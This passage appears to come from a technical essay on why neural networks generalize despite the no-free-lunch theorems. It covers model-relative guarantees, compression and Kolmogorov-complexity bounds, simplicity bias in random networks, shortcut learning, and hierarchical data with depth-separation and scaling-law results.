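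Wolpert speculates that such head-to-head differences might eventually justify preferring cross-validation to anti-cross-validation. But Wolpert and Macready did not know how common these differences are, and their example uses an artificial score. They also proved that the differences vanish when two optimizers visit no points in common, as when two hill climbers start far apart in a large space. The differences therefore give little support to the claim that gradient descent or evolution suits real problems.

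### Algorithms that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the demand for a P(f) that covers all problems because they see no good reason to believe that the universe generates learning problems from an objective distribution. They also point out that many standard learning algorithms need both data and a model, often a set of candidate functions that the user chooses for the task. One can then ask whether an algorithm makes good use of the model it is given.

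Empirical risk minimization, for example, picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Suppose there are |F| candidates and n examples, drawn independently from the same source. The expected error rate of the chosen candidate then exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n).

With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the bound is 2.6 percentage points. It holds for every source of examples, so it requires no assumption about P(f). The opposite procedure, which picks the candidate with the most training errors, ends up equally close to the worst candidate.

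A similar result holds for cross-validation. In a simplified version, the user trains m algorithms on half of n examples and picks the one that does best on the other half. The chosen algorithm's expected error is at most √(ln m / n) above that of the best of the m algorithms. For 100 algorithms and 10,000 examples, that is 2.1 percentage points. Anti-cross-validation picks the algorithm that does worst on the other half, so its expected error approaches that of the worst algorithm as n grows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that it is misleading to call the two methods equally justified.

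These guarantees are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because the best and worst candidates can be equally good. In the oatmeal example, "always tasty" and "never tasty" are each wrong on four of the eight bowls. Neither is worse than the other over all eight, so the guarantee holds even though cross-validation does badly on the unseen bowls. Similarly, if the labels of a huge input space are random, nearly every candidate is wrong on about half the inputs, so getting close to the best one barely improves accuracy.

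A user can often tell from the training error when this happens. If labels are random, the chance that any of a million candidates gets fewer than 40% of 10,000 different training inputs wrong is below one in 10⁸⁰, so a low training error is very strong evidence that the labels are not random. Wolpert's point still holds in a strict sense, because if P(f) is uniform, the labels of unseen inputs remain random even when the training error is low.

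The model-relative reply leaves open which model to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with two models of their functions on the numbers 0 to 18. One contains all functions of the form ax + b, and the other contains those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each has 361 members, so the guarantee is the same for both. But the first contains the function x, while the second instead contains the strange cubic that also fits the three examples. A small model protects against a large gap between training error and true error, but it performs well only if it contains a good approximation to the true function.

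Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification. They also note that deep learning fits their account less neatly, because its method and model are hard to separate. A large neural network can represent a vast range of functions, and the training procedure helps determine which one it computes. So to apply the third premise to neural networks, we have to find out which functions training favours.

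### Different optimizers can match equally well

Many different algorithm vectors can have the same large product with one P(f). In Wolpert and Macready's geometric picture, vectors with equal products lie where two cones meet, one around the uniform distribution and one around P(f). The space has one dimension for each function, so very different vectors can satisfy both conditions. Two optimizers that perform alike under one distribution can perform very differently under another.

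Even the three-point example has several equally good searchers. A searcher can start at any of three points, and it then has two options after seeing a 0 and two after seeing a 1, so there are twelve possible searchers. The four that start in the middle all average 1.75 evaluations on the single-peaked functions, the lowest possible figure. After seeing a 1 in the middle, two of them go right, which is faster on (0, 1, 2), and two go left, which is faster on (2, 1, 0). If one of these functions became more probable than the other, the two searchers that are faster on it would have the lower average.

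The number of equally good optimizers can be enormous. Suppose each of 20 bits adds its own fixed amount to a string's value when it is 1. An optimizer can evaluate any string, flip each bit separately to measure its effect, and then work out and evaluate the best string, using 22 evaluations in all. It can start from any of the 1,048,576 strings and test the bits in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. Two such optimizers that start from opposite strings have no string in common in their first 21 evaluations, but they do equally well.

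If there is only one best string, these optimizers end at the same place. When several solutions are equally good, they may end at different places, because the score depends on the values an optimizer finds and not on where it finds them. On the function (2, 0, 2), for example, a searcher that starts at the left end and one that starts at the right end both find the best value on their first try, but at different points.

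## Simple data and the preference of neural networks for simple functions

To apply the argument from structure to neural networks, we need a feature that real data share and evidence that training favours functions with that feature. The most general candidate is compressibility. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real data sets have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks prefer functions that also have it. If both are true, one kind of learner could do well on very different problems.

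### Compressing labels with a classifier

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but every compressed copy of a data set puts an upper limit on it. Goldblum and colleagues compress the labels of a data set with a trained classifier. For each input, the classifier gives every possible label a probability. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can then store a label of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a label with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Anyone who wants to recover the labels also needs the classifier, so its description counts too. For inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ,

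K(labels | inputs) ≤ −Σ log₂ h(yᵢ | xᵢ) + K(h) + 2 log₂ K(h) + c,

where h(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier h gives to the correct label, K(h) is the length of its shortest description, and c is a small constant.

Listing the labels of 50,000 images in ten equally common classes directly takes about 166,000 bits. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, the coded labels take only 7,600 bits. The classifier therefore saves space if its description is shorter than about 158,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. An ordinary network is far too big for this, since a million parameters of 32 bits each take 32 million bits.

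Goldblum and colleagues get below the limit with a method that Lotfi and colleagues published in 2022. Training adjusts only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a fixed random rule turns them into all of the network's parameters. The method also rounds the adjusted numbers to save space. The code for the network and the decoder adds about 2.5 kilobytes. The total was well below the length of the plain list for most of the tables they tried and for the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

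The chance that random labels compress by even 1,000 bits is below one in 10³⁰⁰. The result also bears on the exact condition for breaking the no-free-lunch theorem, which compares functions with the same histogram. Goldblum and colleagues balanced the classes in their tables, so the savings cannot come from one label being more common. In the image example, fixing the number of images in each class shortens the plain list by fewer than 100 bits. Any larger saving must come from how the labels depend on the inputs, and nearly all shuffled copies of the labels lack such a pattern.

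The inputs are also compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used the general-purpose program bzip2 to compress Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes and speech recordings to 8.36 gigabytes. When they randomly shuffled the same data first, the reviews compressed to 837 megabytes and the recordings to 9.69 gigabytes.

### What a short description guarantees

A short description also limits how much worse a classifier can do on new examples than on its training data. For a classifier chosen before anyone sees the data, the chance that its true error rate exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent examples. But nobody knows in advance which classifier training will produce, so the guarantee has to cover all of them at once. We therefore divide a total failure probability δ among them, and give a classifier with a K-bit description the share δ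 · 2^(−K). These shares add up to at most δ, provided that no description is the beginning of another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to the share and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With K = 10,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the last term is 26 percentage points for 50,000 examples and 6 for a million. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a huge network gets a good guarantee if it compresses well after training. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites a result from this family of bounds for a network with millions of parameters. With at least 95% probability, the network's error rate on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%, compared with 90% for random guessing.

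Goldblum and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on tables, a kind of data the networks were not designed for. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters all over an image, which helps when neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting images. Neighbouring columns have no special relation, but the networks still classified well, and the compression bounds came close to their measured error rates. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity explains the networks' success on tables almost entirely. The experiment is good evidence that this success does not depend on spatial structure, but it does not show that convolutional networks are a good choice for tables compared with other methods,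 since the same guarantee applies to any learner that finds an equally short and accurate classifier.

The same formula shows that choosing a model by cross-validation causes little overfitting. Suppose someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best. Goldblum and colleagues state that, with 99% probability, its true error exceeds its measured error by less than 3.4 percentage points, though their formula gives 2.4 points. Like the earlier guarantee for cross-validation, this one is useful only if at least one of the models suits the problem.

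### Sequences that language models favour

Goldblum and colleagues measured the preference for simplicity directly in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They generated number sequences from small formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i yields a sequence that begins 0, 3, 8, 15. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. On average, the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than a much smaller one did.

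GPT-3 may have picked up this preference from its training text, so the researchers repeated the test with untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. They had each copy write a sequence of ten binary digits, and measured complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, only four have a complexity of 1 or 2, and 52 have a complexity of 5 or less. The untrained models produced simpler sequences exponentially more often, and trained models favoured them even more strongly.

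An untrained model that predicts the next symbol is right exactly half the time on average over all sequences of length ten, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires, but it does better on simple ones. This test measures simplicity by repetition, which is a narrow criterion. A short program can also produce sequences that never repeat, and the test would count them as complex.

### Random networks on 128 inputs

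A preference for simplicity could accompany good performance without causing it. To find out, one has to change the preference and see whether performance follows. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did this on a problem small enough to analyse in detail. (A preprint appeared in 2023.)

They studied functions that give each string of seven bits the value 0 or 1. There are 128 such strings, and therefore 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Their network had ten layers, each 40 units wide, and could represent every one of these functions. They gave it random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequency of each function f estimates Q(f), the probability that a random network computes f. (Q(f) is a property of the network, unlike P(f), which describes the problems it will face.) To measure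 complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated pieces.

Simple functions were vastly more probable than complex ones. This simplicity bias is hard to change much in most networks. With the common ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the scale of the random weights hardly affects it. Mingard and colleagues instead used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. When the weights of such a network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the network computes more complicated functions. Raising the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 therefore weakens the simplicity bias without changing the architecture.

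They then picked a target function, trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target. A learner that picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data does no better than chance on the test inputs. On simple targets, the network with small weights made far fewer errors than the one with large weights. It typically learned functions somewhat simpler than the target, while the large-weight network learned more complex ones.

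The scale of the weights affects other things besides simplicity, such as how training proceeds, so this comparison alone does not establish the cause. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the outcome from Q(f) without training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 10% and m is 64, that is about 0.1%. Multiplying this by the probability that a random network has a given complexity predicts how complex the trained network's function will be. The predictions matched the main pattern for both weight scales, several targets and several training set sizes.

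This suggests that gradient descent finds roughly the functions one would get by drawing random weights until a network happened to fit the data. Wilson cites experiments in which other researchers did this on small problems and got networks that generalized about as well as trained ones. Much of the match between deep learning and its problems would then come from the architecture, and gradient descent would mainly make the search practical. Mingard and colleagues expect that the features networks learn during training also help explain why networks outperform other methods on large data sets.

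### Why a weaker preference fails

Even the large-weight network was strongly biased toward simple functions. The researchers estimated that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so complex functions can together still be more probable than simple ones.

Suppose Q(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK). The total probability of all functions of complexity K is then proportional to

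2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

If α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. If α = 0.8, each function with a complexity of 20 bits is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as probable as each function with a complexity of 120 bits. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions at 120 bits, so the network is still about a million times as likely to compute one of those.

Mingard and colleagues found that the small-weight network was close to the case α = 1, with a nearly flat distribution over complexity. The large-weight network mostly produced complex functions, and training did not overcome this bias.

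They also tried forbidding all functions above a chosen complexity. With 100 training inputs, the learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the data did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew steadily as the limit rose further. The small-weight network's error barely changed, because it rarely learned complex functions even when they were allowed.

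Mingard and colleagues found similar behavior in larger networks trained on real images, either 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Larger weights and more layers made random networks more complex and trained ones less accurate. These problems are too big for the full calculation, so the evidence here is only that simplicity and accuracy declined together.

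### Complex targets

On very complex targets, both networks did poorly, and the advantage of the simpler one disappeared. Similarly, in the image experiments, the gap between the networks narrowed when the researchers replaced 25% or 50% of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex.

The no-free-lunch theorem requires gains on some targets to be offset by an equal total loss on others, but that loss can be spread over a very large number of targets. Fewer than one function in a billion has a description more than 30 bits shorter than its list of values. A learner that predicted all of those perfectly would have to average below 50% accuracy on the rest, but by less than a ten-millionth of a percentage point. A simplicity bias can therefore help greatly on simple problems while barely reducing accuracy on a typical complex one, where no method would have done well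 anyway. The loss can still be large on particular problems that are only moderately complex, and whether those occur in practice depends on P(f).

### Does simplicity explain success?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantees depend on a limited set of candidate functions, which large networks lack. In an experiment published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that standard networks could fit randomly labeled images almost perfectly, even though the same networks generalize well when the labels are real.

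Researchers now usually explain good generalization by the simplicity of the one function that training selects, rather than by the simplicity of the whole set of candidates. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this explanation leaves a gap, because they know of no theorem connecting a single function's simplicity with generalization that is comparable to those for a whole set. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an established principle of method.

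The compression bound above may seem to be exactly such a theorem, since it applies to a single classifier. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that bounds of this kind are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions, which is an assumption about the problem. The bound also works with any code that one fixes in advance, including one that gives short names to the strange cubics of Ebtekar and colleagues. (In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg likewise points out that the measure used by Mingard and colleagues is one computable description length among many.)

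Wilson defends the appeal to simplicity, arguing that a learner should be able to represent almost any function but mildly prefer simple ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. One example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that grows with the power of x. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one and uses the higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's tests on three target curves, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of the same degree, on both small and large data sets.

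Such a learner can also fit random labels, so Wilson sees nothing mysterious in Zhang's result. A network that has memorized random labels does not compress well, so its bound is useless, while a network trained on real labels can have a small compressed size and a useful bound. According to Wilson, larger networks often compress to a smaller total size after training than smaller networks do, which would help explain why adding parameters often improves performance.

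Wilson is right that one can check the guarantee without assuming anything about P(f), as long as the examples are independent and come from a single source. After training a network, one can compute the bound from its training error and compressed size. But this does not explain why a short and accurate description existed. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues support Sterkenburg on this point, because the same network with the same bias succeeded on simple targets and failed on complex ones.

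The evidence that data are simple is also partly circular. Goldblum and colleagues show that labels are compressible by training networks that predict them well. A problem on which networks fail would look incompressible under this test, even if some other short description existed. The shuffling experiment with bzip2 avoids this problem, but it tests the inputs, not the labels.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to close the gap. The first is to assume that the world as a whole is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. The second is to attribute some of the simplicity to people, who select, measure and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns to find. The third is to settle for assumptions about particular domains. They cite work by Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that deep networks succeed on images because images have specific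 statistical regularities that the networks can use. This third approach is the easiest to test, but taking it means giving up the claim that a single preference for simplicity explains success everywhere.

### Tasks where the preference hurts

If simplicity suits only some domains, weakening networks' preference for it should improve them on others. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function, a rule such as ReLU that turns a unit's total input into its output. They represented the rule as a curve with about 50 adjustable points and searched for the curve that made freshly initialized networks generalize best on a given task. They measured complexity by adding up all the rises and falls in a network's output along straight lines between training examples.

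For image classification, the search for new activation functions brought almost no improvement over ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoothed version that resembles another popular activation function. With the same images and correct answers, the new activation functions clearly improved accuracy when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as the value of a handwritten digit, instead of choosing among ten categories. In this setting, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. So whether a preference for simplicity helps can depend on how the problem is posed.

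Standard ReLU networks generally did worse on 16 tabular data sets than decision trees, which split the data on one column at a time. Networks with learned activation functions closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and these networks could represent such jumps. The results are consistent with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that a network made for images can learn from tables, but they show that learning from a type of data is a much lower standard than being well matched to it.

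The differences were largest on 22 arithmetic and algorithmic tasks. A single activation function optimized for all of them together reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function converged about ten times as fast. All the networks were small, and the comparison somewhat favours the learned functions because the researchers tuned them on the same tasks.

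These tasks also pose a problem for the idea that the shared structure is low Kolmogorov complexity. Wrap-around addition has a very short program, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but its answers jump each time the sum wraps around. The activation functions that worked best for it looked like sine waves, which repeat as the task does. ReLU networks therefore seem to favour something closer to smoothness than to short programs. Smoothness and short programs often go together, as they apparently do in image classification, but a function with a short program can still be a poor match for a standard network.

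Teney and colleagues accept that the usual bias toward simple functions works very well on average. They add that researchers found today's activation functions by trial and error, largely on image tasks, so the good match with images is to be expected.

### Shortcuts and the amount of data

A simple function can also fit the training data by relying on the wrong feature. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues combined a handwritten digit and a photograph into one picture, and either part was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph predicted the label, their accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing.

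Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a theory of when networks abandon such shortcuts. They treat a network as if it minimized the total length of a two-part message, one part describing the function and the other correcting its predictions. Leaving out a term that is the same for every function, the expected length is

L + N · d,

where L is the length of the function's description, N is the number of training examples, and d is the average number of extra bits per label that the function's inaccuracy costs. Suppose a shortcut has L = 100 and d = 0.5, and a more accurate function has L = 1,100 and d = 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter message up to 2,500 examples, and the accurate function does so beyond that.

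Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, where networks had to tell whether the digit was below or above 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark on each picture showed which of several sources it came from. Combining the watermark with the other clues gave the best predictions on the training sources, but required the network to memorize many arbitrary patterns. The researchers report that the clues the networks used followed the sequence the theory predicts.

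More data therefore helps at first, because it makes the digit's shape worth learning instead of its colour. The theory predicts that with still more data the network will start using the watermarks, and its accuracy on pictures from a new source may then drop.

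## Hierarchical problems and what deep networks gain on them

Many researchers think that deep networks succeed because real problems are hierarchical, which is a more specific property than having a short description. Sentences consist of phrases, and phrases consist of words. In a photograph, a face contains eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges. A program can recognize the face by finding edges, combining nearby edges into eyes and a mouth, and combining those into a face. No step has to consider all the pixels at once.

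Mathematically, this is a compositional function, a function built from smaller functions that each take only a few inputs. With eight inputs and parts that take two inputs each, it can look like this:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

A deep network can copy this arrangement because each layer computes new values from the previous layer's values. A shallow network has only one layer of units between input and output.

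### Representing a hierarchy

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, compared how many units the two kinds of network need. Let d be the number of inputs, e the largest error we accept, and m the smoothness of the function, meaning the number of times one can differentiate it with bounded results. For a general function of this kind, a shallow network needs on the order of

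e^(−d/m)

units, and this is the best possible figure. If the function is a binary tree of two-input parts, a deep network with the same tree shape needs only about

(d − 1) · e^(−2/m).

For d = 8, m = 2 and e = 0.1, that is 10,000 units for the shallow network and 70 for the deep one, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the number of inputs to 16 raises these to 100 million and 150.

The second formula follows from the first. Each part has two inputs, so about e^(−2/m) units can approximate it, and the tree has d − 1 parts. Errors in the lower parts feed into the higher ones, but because the parts are smooth, a small error in a part's inputs causes only a proportionally small error in its output. The network can have extra connections, as long as it includes all those in the tree.

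The comparison is not quite fair, since the shallow figure is for smooth functions in general and the deep figure is for compositional ones. A shallow network might need fewer units for compositional functions too. Ruling this out requires a proof that shallow networks cannot efficiently represent particular compositional functions.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple example found by Matus Telgarsky. The tent function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each time it is applied to its own output, the number of peaks doubles, so 20 applications produce a zigzag with 524,288 peaks. A deep network can produce this zigzag with 20 layers of two ReLU units each, or 40 units in all. A shallow network needs more than a million units, because each ReLU unit adds at most one bend to the graph. Telgarsky's theorem extends the comparison to networks that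 have several layers but are still much shallower than the deep one.

Depth can therefore greatly reduce the number of units needed to represent some functions. But a zigzag with half a million peaks is not a typical learning problem, and training may still fail to find a function that the network could represent. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) notes that approximation results do not explain why such functions can be learned from a feasible number of examples.

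### Learning a hierarchy from examples

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of artificial problems called the random hierarchy model. Each example starts as a label, which a rule replaces with a short string of high-level features, say two. Further rules replace each of these with two lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the lowest-level features and has to recover the label.

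Each label or feature has m alternative replacements, called synonyms, and the generator picks one at random each time. The rules are also chosen at random, but they stay fixed for the whole problem. No two features share a replacement, so the bottom row always determines the label.

Suppose there are three levels, eight labels, eight features at each level and eight synonyms for each. An input then has eight symbols, and all 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible inputs occur. Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks learn such problems from about

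n · m^L

examples, where n is the number of labels. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in 4,096 of the possible inputs. By "learn" they mean that the error rate on new inputs falls below a tenth of that of guessing.

Shallow networks did far worse. In tests on inputs of four symbols, they needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible inputs just to get the error rate 30% below that of guessing. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input length, while n · m^L grows only as a power of the length.

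The deep networks did not need an architecture designed for the task. Convolutional networks shaped like the tree succeeded, but so did fully connected networks with enough layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. Depth alone was not enough, because deep networks trained in a "lazy" regime, where the hidden features hardly change from their random starting values, also needed exponentially many examples. A random network's bias towards certain functions therefore cannot fully explain success on these problems.

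### Why correlations make the difference

Because the rules are random, any given pair of symbols at the bottom is more common under some labels than under others. Synonyms are interchangeable, so they have the same frequencies under every label. A learner can find synonyms by looking for pairs with matching frequencies. It can then replace each group of synonymous pairs with one symbol, which halves the length of the input, and repeat the process one level up. Cagnetta and colleagues found that trained networks do something similar. The networks' hidden layers stopped reacting to swaps between synonyms at about the same number of training examples as the networks needed to learn the task.

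A rough calculation gives the number of examples. For a given label, m^L sequences of choices lead to the pair at a given position, one choice per level. With v features at each level, these sequences are spread over m·v possible pairs, so each pair gets m^L/(mv) of them on average. Random counts vary by about the square root of their average, so the relative differences in frequency are about

√(mv / m^L).

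In a training set of P examples, each combination of label and pair occurs about P/(nmv) times, which gives a relative sampling error of about

√(nmv / P).

The real differences become visible once the sampling error falls to their size, at P = n · m^L examples. In the example with n = m = 8, the differences and the sampling error are both about 35% at 4,096 examples.

Cagnetta and colleagues then removed the correlations by choosing rules under which every pair is equally common under every label. The parity function is the smallest example. Even convolutional networks whose structure matched the tree did little better than guessing, in some cases after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

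This is the most informative result in the paper because the two versions are otherwise so similar. Both are hierarchies of two-input functions with very short descriptions. For the example above, the three tables of rules take at most about 520 bits to write down, while a list of all the labels takes 50 million. Learning required more than a hierarchy and a short description, because the low-level parts also had to carry some information about the label before the network had worked out the levels in between.

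The paper compares the model with real images using CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, which is about what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs, and the range is wide, so the agreement is only weak support for the model.

### Proofs about learning

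In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn random hierarchy models from only slightly more than m^L examples. The proof applies to a network trained one layer at a time with gradient descent, and it assumes that the designer knows how many symbols each rule produces. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially many examples on these problems.

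Ren and colleagues also give three general conditions for this kind of training to work, which they present as sufficient but not necessary. The output must correlate with the lower-level parts, the signal that a lower layer receives from the output must not lead it to overfit, and fitting that signal must produce features that the next layer can use.

The second paper proves both halves for a different family of functions. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, considered inputs that are each +1 or −1. With eight inputs, their simplest example is a weighted sum of these three functions:

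- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

A deep network can first learn the products of the four pairs, then multiply those to get the products of four, and then multiply those to get the product of eight. Without the shorter products, it would have to find the product of eight among all possible products. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,024 inputs take eleven layers.

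If their size is polynomial in the number of inputs, networks with a fixed number of layers cannot even approximate these functions once that number is large. The proof of this assumes smooth activation functions and bounded weights, so it does not cover ReLU. The proof that deeper networks can learn the functions uses coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, instead of ordinary gradient descent. The paper is still the first to prove that trained networks whose depth grows in this way have an advantage over all networks of fixed depth. Earlier results of this kind mostly compared two layers with three.

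### From artificial hierarchies to text

Several papers have adapted the random hierarchy model to the task language models are trained on, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the last symbol of an artificial sentence. The error fell in steps as the training data grew. The networks first used only the neighbouring symbol, then longer and longer stretches of the sentence as they had enough data to detect the weaker correlations between distant symbols.

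Some constructions are much more common than others in real language, so Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the rules very unequal frequencies. These frequencies determine how quickly the error falls with more data when the task is to recover the label. When the task is to predict the next token, they change the details of the learning curve but not its overall slope.

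Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, took the idea to real text. They measured two properties of a text collection:

- how fast the correlation between two tokens declines with the distance n between them, which is roughly as n^(−β)
- how fast the remaining uncertainty about the next token declines as one sees more of the n preceding tokens, which is roughly as n^(−γ)

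With P tokens of training data, sampling noise hides correlations weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it makes good use of everything within that distance, the part of its error that more data could remove should decline as

P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that language models wrote, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much data should then extend the usable context 3.7-fold and reduce the removable error by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141, so the predicted reduction is about 28%. The researchers trained small language models on both collections, and the measured slopes agreed well with the predictions without any further parameters being fitted to the learning curves.

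This strongly supports the idea that correlations control what networks learn and when. It is less direct evidence for hierarchy, because the formula does not include a tree. A hierarchy would produce correlations that decline in this way, but other kinds of structure might too. The test also covers distances of only a few tens of tokens, while current models use contexts thousands of times longer.

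A regular learning curve on its own is even weaker evidence of hierarchy. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs, where the next step depends only on the current position. The error declined as a power of the amount of data, even though the correlations in the data followed no power law.

### Shuffling the pixels

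The order of the pixels affects how well a convolutional network performs, because each of its filters takes input from only a small patch of neighbouring pixels. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) measured how much the network gains from the original order. Ivan rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same random way and retrained the networks from scratch. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

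| Images | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The convolutional network was better on all three collections of original images but worse on the shuffled versions of all three. On photographs, shuffling eliminated its lead of almost 30 percentage points. Cutting the photographs into 16 square pieces and rearranging them also reduced its accuracy considerably, even though each piece was intact.

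The fully connected network trains equally well with or without the shuffle. Each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel, so if we move the weights in the same way as the pixels, the output stays the same. Training also starts from random weights that are drawn the same way for every position, so neither pixel order has an advantage.

The convolutional network lost its advantage on the shuffled images because related pixels were no longer close together. A preference for short descriptions cannot explain this. A rearrangement of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixel positions takes only about 1.1 kilobytes to write down, so a short program that labels the original images needs to be only slightly longer to label the shuffled ones. The network still did much better than the 10% expected from guessing, which fits Goldblum and colleagues' finding that convolutional networks can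 learn from tables.

The experiment does not test the no-free-lunch theorem itself, because it shuffles coordinates, while the theorem is about shuffling whole inputs. Three bits can be rearranged in only 3! = 6 ways, but the eight possible three-bit inputs can be rearranged in 8! = 40,320 ways. Rearranging the bits never changes the number of ones in an input or the number of places where two inputs differ. Two photographs that are similar pixel by pixel are therefore still similar after Ivan's shuffle.

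Most of the theorem's permutations would replace each photograph with an unrelated pattern of pixels. Similar photographs would no longer have similar patterns, so a fully connected network would do no better than chance on new patterns. This network therefore has an inductive bias too, though one that does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, and its 59.3% on photographs shows that the bias matches something in them.

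### Built-in and learned structure

Convolution builds two assumptions into a network. The first is locality, which means each unit takes input from only a small patch. The second is weight sharing, which means the same filter applies everywhere in the image. Poggio and colleagues argue that locality gives deep convolutional networks their exponential advantage, since their formula for deep networks does not require any weights to be equal. They also trained local networks on CIFAR-10 with and without weight sharing, and both kinds did clearly better than fully connected networks, including one with the same number of layers.

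Weight sharing can still greatly reduce the amount of data a network needs. In the artificial languages of Cagnetta and colleagues, the same rules apply at every position in the sentence, so a convolutional network that has learned a rule in one place can use it everywhere. The network can then relate the last symbol to features it has already learned, which correlate with that symbol more strongly than distant raw symbols do.

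Transformers make neither assumption. In a transformer, each position can draw on any other, and the network has to learn from the data which ones matter. Ignoring a constant factor, the theory gives these numbers of examples for learning the first ℓ levels of the hierarchy:

- v · m^(ℓ+2) for a convolutional network
- v · m^(2ℓ+1) for a transformer

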